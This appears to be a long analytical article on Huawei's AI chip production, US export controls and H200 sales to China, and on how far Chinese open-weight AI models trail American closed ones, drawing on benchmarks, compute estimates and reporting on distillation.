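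Huawei didn't make all those dies in China, either. TSMC produced nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The Wire China reports that the Chinese company Sophgo diverted them. Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, more than any of these estimates for 2025, and McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Cs sold up to then. Nvidia had cited the stockpile as evidence of Huawei's strength. Lennart Heim, an independent AI chip researcher, drew the opposite conclusion, because a company that could make so many chips at home would have had no reason to use TSMC. Poor enforcement contributed a good deal to Huawei's growth in those years, so that growth is a bad guide to what Chinese factories can do.

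Researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so 400,000 910Cs equal 240,000 H100s. If all 4.5 million chips Nvidia made in 2025 had only matched the H100, Huawei's output would have been 5.3% of Nvidia's in computing power. But about 80% of Nvidia's output was its newer Blackwell generation, the best of which is around four times as powerful as an H100, and this lowers Huawei's share to roughly 2%.

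Patel said that Huawei's 910C had a half to a third of an H200's performance. Huang gave his usual answer of more chips and cheap power. "They use twice as many," he replied, adding that Huawei, as a networking company, knew how to connect large numbers of chips. McGuire accepts most of this. He told ChinaTalk that in his work for the US government he had assumed Huawei could connect its chips with no loss.

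The difficulty is making enough chips. If each 910C has 60% of an H100's performance, Huawei would have needed about 20 million of them to match Nvidia's 2025 output, roughly fifty times the median estimate of what it made. Cheap electricity would help Huawei run that many chips, but not manufacture them. On ChinaTalk, McGuire did the equivalent calculation for 2027, assuming for simplicity that both companies make only their best chip. By that calculation, Huawei would need about 200 million chips, which would take 11 million silicon wafers even under fairly generous assumptions about how many chips work. TSMC produces about 17 million wafers a year in total.

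Huang does not have to show that Huawei can equal Nvidia, though, because he claimed that China already had enough compute. He told Patel that American compute was a hundred times greater than anywhere else's, which is a larger gap than McGuire argues for. Whether China has enough depends on what Chinese laboratories are trying to do, and has little to do with Huawei's share of chips or computing power.

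### The forecast against 2026

Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history. But Huawei's total revenue in 2025 was its second-highest, Deccan Herald reports. Revenue rose 2.2% to 880.9 billion yuan ($127.5 billion), short of the 891 billion yuan of 2020. Sales at the company's cloud computing business fell. Huang may have been thinking of AI chips, but they brought in $7.5 billion, only about 6% of Huawei's revenue.

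When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said, "A ton. Millions." Nvidia's own report to the government estimated fewer, with 200,000 to 450,000 chips in 2024 and a million in 2025, or less than 1.5 million in total. If Huawei had sold two million in 2025, its reported revenue would work out at under $4,000 a chip, which is very cheap for a data-centre processor. "Millions" is a fair description of the dies that TSMC made, and perhaps Huang meant those.

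Huawei is nevertheless growing fast. According to Arámburo, the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, based on orders it had already received. Most were for the Ascend 950PR, which entered mass production in March. The buyers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which would once have bought from Nvidia. Their orders are the best evidence that the loss of Nvidia's chips, whichever government caused it, has brought Huawei money.

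McGuire's forecast has largely held up, with Huawei near the top of his range. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of all AI compute sold worldwide at about 3%, while McGuire measured Huawei against Nvidia alone. He put Google's output in 2025 at about a third of Nvidia's. If that ratio still held in early 2026, Huawei's 3% of the world total would be at least 4% of Nvidia's output, the figure in McGuire's generous case for the year. One quarter's sales are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that Huawei is falling short of his median case.

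He may prove too pessimistic about the timing. He expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei's efforts to get round the limits of Chinese factories with a new chip design called LogicFolding, larger clusters and its own memory, but still places Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's best.

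SMIC's factories are still limited. When McGuire wrote, they were working at 7 nanometres, several steps behind the process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and he blamed this on the controls on chipmaking tools. Huang did not dispute the 7-nanometre figure when Patel raised it. He said such chips were "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and were good enough because laboratories had trained most current models on Hopper. That comparison is too generous to SMIC by one generation, since Nvidia's last 7-nanometre chip was the A100 of 2020.

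Huang also said that China had plenty of HBM2, an old type of high-bandwidth memory. The H200 uses HBM3e, which is several versions newer. Heim told The Wire China that the 950PR falls short of the H200 because its memory is slower. Memory was still a problem in September 2026, when *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reported that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory costs climbed. That month, the Chinese memory company CXMT announced a new generation of chips, but the products it showed were LPDDR5X, a low-power memory for phones and similar devices. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei had admitted its supply could not keep up with demand.

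That admission weakens Huang's case for selling to China to deprive Huawei of revenue. Competition from Nvidia might have forced Huawei to lower its prices, but a large shipment of H200s in 2026 would mainly have added to China's compute.

### Washington reopens sales and Beijing holds back

Huang argued that the United States should let Nvidia compete in China, and since July 2025 it has partly done so. That month it let H20 sales resume, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the administration began considering applications case by case, subject to security conditions and a 25% tariff, which it collects by routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States. By May it had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

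Very few H200s reached China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James writes that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November, according to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

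On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. The previous quarter's $2.4 billion of sales can't have included much of the Hong Kong stockpile, since 600,000 chips at that total would have cost only $4,000 each.

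Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips all year, though some of the orders may not be filled. Huang was right that these customers would choose Nvidia if they could, but by the autumn Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep the H200 from them.

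In December 2025, responding to the H200 approval, McGuire said China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get Washington to approve a better chip, because China was so short of chips that any American ones would help. The only alternative he considered was that Beijing did not understand how short it was. The H200 approval fitted the bargaining explanation, but Beijing then restricted that chip too. It could be holding out for Blackwell, which the United States still withholds, though a government that was only bargaining would have had good reason to take the H200s in the meantime.

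The conditions that Beijing attached look more like industrial policy. According to a report by The Information, cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, with total approvals that might stay below 200,000. For running models, the officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips. This gives laboratories some Nvidia chips for the work where Chinese ones are weakest and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. Beijing would have reason to keep this arrangement whatever Washington offers next.

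It is harder to say how far the controls caused that choice. Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022, but it still let Nvidia dominate the market. Washington then cut off the A100, its replacement and the H20 in turn, so a Chinese official who approved dependence on the H200 in 2026 would have been betting that Washington would not do this a fourth time. Huang can fairly say that the controls made that bet look foolish. But the same history weakens the case for his remedy, because a new licence does not restore confidence that Washington will keep granting licences.

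## Is China behind in AI, and what does that say about the controls?

Huang also claims that Chinese AI carried on unharmed, and in April 2025 he briefly went further and said China was not behind. Whether it is behind depends on whether one compares chips, researchers or AI models. China is clearly behind in chips, as Huang himself has said, and it has far fewer of them. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In researchers, China may well be ahead. Huang says it has half the world's AI researchers, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that it publishes more AI papers than any other country, though neither count measures the quality of the work.

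Models are what researchers produce with the chips, so they are the best test of whether the controls held China back.

### The gap between models

China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, while the leading American models are closed. Most measurements of the gap therefore compare open models with closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

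By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, or 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, so a lag like this can have causes other than a chip shortage.

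Epoch AI used its own index to measure the gap in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a comparison between "today's" best open model and closed models of six or seven months ago. GLM-5.3 was already out in mid-August, so if Epoch counted back from October, about two of those months had passed since its release.

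The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made similar comparisons. So have *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compared with earlier closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
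| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
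| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions they have seen, or train on those questions by accident, and neither is possible with a private test. The gap can also disappear on a single benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them.

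All these figures leave out the models that American companies have not released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes data on the company's internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's general index. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scores 179.4. An internal model from September scores 181.8, and one from November scores 186.3. If a Chinese laboratory had matched Fable 5.2 in early December, it would still have been more than two months behind Anthropic's internal models.

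Chinese labs have unreleased models too, which partly offsets the unreleased American ones. But Axios notes that some American labs are slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese labs continue with theirs, so the true gap is probably larger than the gap between released models.

Even so, China's lag is a matter of months, and it has narrowed in cybersecurity. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Huang was wrong to say that China is not behind, but he immediately corrected himself to "right behind us", which was fair.

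### Where Chinese laboratories got their computing power

Chinese laboratories have used a great deal of American technology, so a small gap is weaker evidence against the controls than it would be if they had kept up without it. The controls' effect is the difference between today's gap and the gap that would exist if China could buy whatever it wanted, and nobody can observe the second gap. Without the controls, China might be level with the United States or ahead of it.

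Some of the chips Chinese laboratories used were legal. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800. R1 shows what a good laboratory could do with chips that the first controls failed to stop. It is much weaker evidence of how Chinese laboratories would have managed under rules that worked as Washington intended.

Smugglers also brought chips into China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. (The lead author is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) That figure is the power the chips use, and it excludes the weakened models Nvidia made for China. If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run a million of them. A million H100s have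 about four times the computing power of all the chips Huawei made in 2025, based on the median estimate.

SemiAnalysis took the figure from a commercial database and did not show how it was calculated, so it deserves some caution. Huang said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. If SemiAnalysis is even half right, he was badly mistaken, and smuggling has been a larger source of computing power than Huawei's entire 2025 output.

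Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. This was legal because the chips never entered the country, and it let laboratories use chips that Nvidia could not sell them. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis defended the arrangement, arguing that American companies earned the profits, Washington could monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost at once, and China had slightly less reason to use its own chips. They wanted Washington to restrict chipmaking tools instead, and thought something like the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which Huang had fought, made the most sense.

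Washington restricted the rentals anyway. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Licensing now depends on who will use a chip as well as where it is going. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 came out before the rule, so today's gap cannot show whether the rule works.

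Chinese laboratories have used American models as well as American chips, by training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. Distillation gives a laboratory some of the benefit of the stronger model without requiring all the computing power that went into it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*).

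Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. Reuters (November 2026) cites one unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. The commentator 佘 (2026) takes the Chinese side in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. He relays Moonshot's statement that its earlier Kimi K3 improved mainly because of original changes to the model's architecture, and points out that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

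That is good evidence that distillation does not fully explain Chinese labs' progress. It may still have contributed a lot, since a lab can combine a new architecture with training data taken from other models, and can keep using outputs it collected before the defences were in place. Distillation would also help explain why the gap stays at a few months, because each stronger American model gives Chinese labs better material to learn from, but does not enable them to overtake it.

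### Does a shortage of compute hold them back?

In the December 2025 paper *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek acknowledged that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models. It said this was because it had used less computing power in training, and that it planned to use more. This explanation is more credible because DeepSeek was describing a specific weakness to other specialists and planned an expensive remedy, though a lack of computing power is also easier to admit than poor methods.

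*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. By Raschka's method, a laboratory that releases a model two months behind the frontier and its next one six months later is eight months behind just before the second release. With a year between releases, it would be fourteen months behind. Other Chinese laboratories might release models in between, and Moonshot might find other chips. But if the company with China's best model expects to slow down this much, American hardware did a lot to keep its lag small in late 2026.

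Huang thinks scarcity has made Chinese researchers more inventive, and some evidence supports this. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to other work, towards getting more from limited hardware, for instance by compressing models and running them more efficiently. They also counted how often developers copied public language-model code to work on it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and 0.012 per American one.

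The difference is small, about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and the study shows an association without establishing the cause. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and changed AI research everywhere. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their techniques, so American laboratories can apply them to a much larger stock of chips.

In the April 2026 interview, Huang made the stronger claim that China already had all the compute it needed. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", but gave no figure. He said the same kind and amount of capacity was "abundantly available in China" and that the country had empty data centres with power already connected.

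A few minutes later Huang praised Chinese researchers for inventing clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute". Both statements can be true only if China has enough computing power to train a model like Mythos but not enough for everything else its labs want to do.

Kaplan's December 2026 article supports Huang more than most defenders of the controls would like. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He and a colleague, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer.

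An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40% of that capacity, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or about 100 days on 29,000 chips. Huawei's 910C has 60% of the H100's performance, so the same run would need about 48,000 of them to finish in the same time. Huawei made several times that many in 2025, so China can do a training run of this size if its engineers can keep that many chips working together.

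Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that it is consistent with Mythos having used more computing power. Huang may be right about Mythos, but Kaplan's figure does not confirm it.

Laboratories also use chips for more than the final training run. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Huang told Patel that "great computer science is where the lever is", and treated China's many researchers as its decisive advantage. But inventing better algorithms also takes compute, as Schneider objected, so a shortage of chips slows the progress Huang was counting on.

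Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach any given ability, which limits how long the controls can keep it from China. GLM-5.3, released about four months after the interview, partly supports Huang's claim that China had enough computing power for the hacking abilities that worried Patel. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. But Patel had already accepted that China would develop these abilities, and a lead of a few months helps American companies only if they use it to repair their software.
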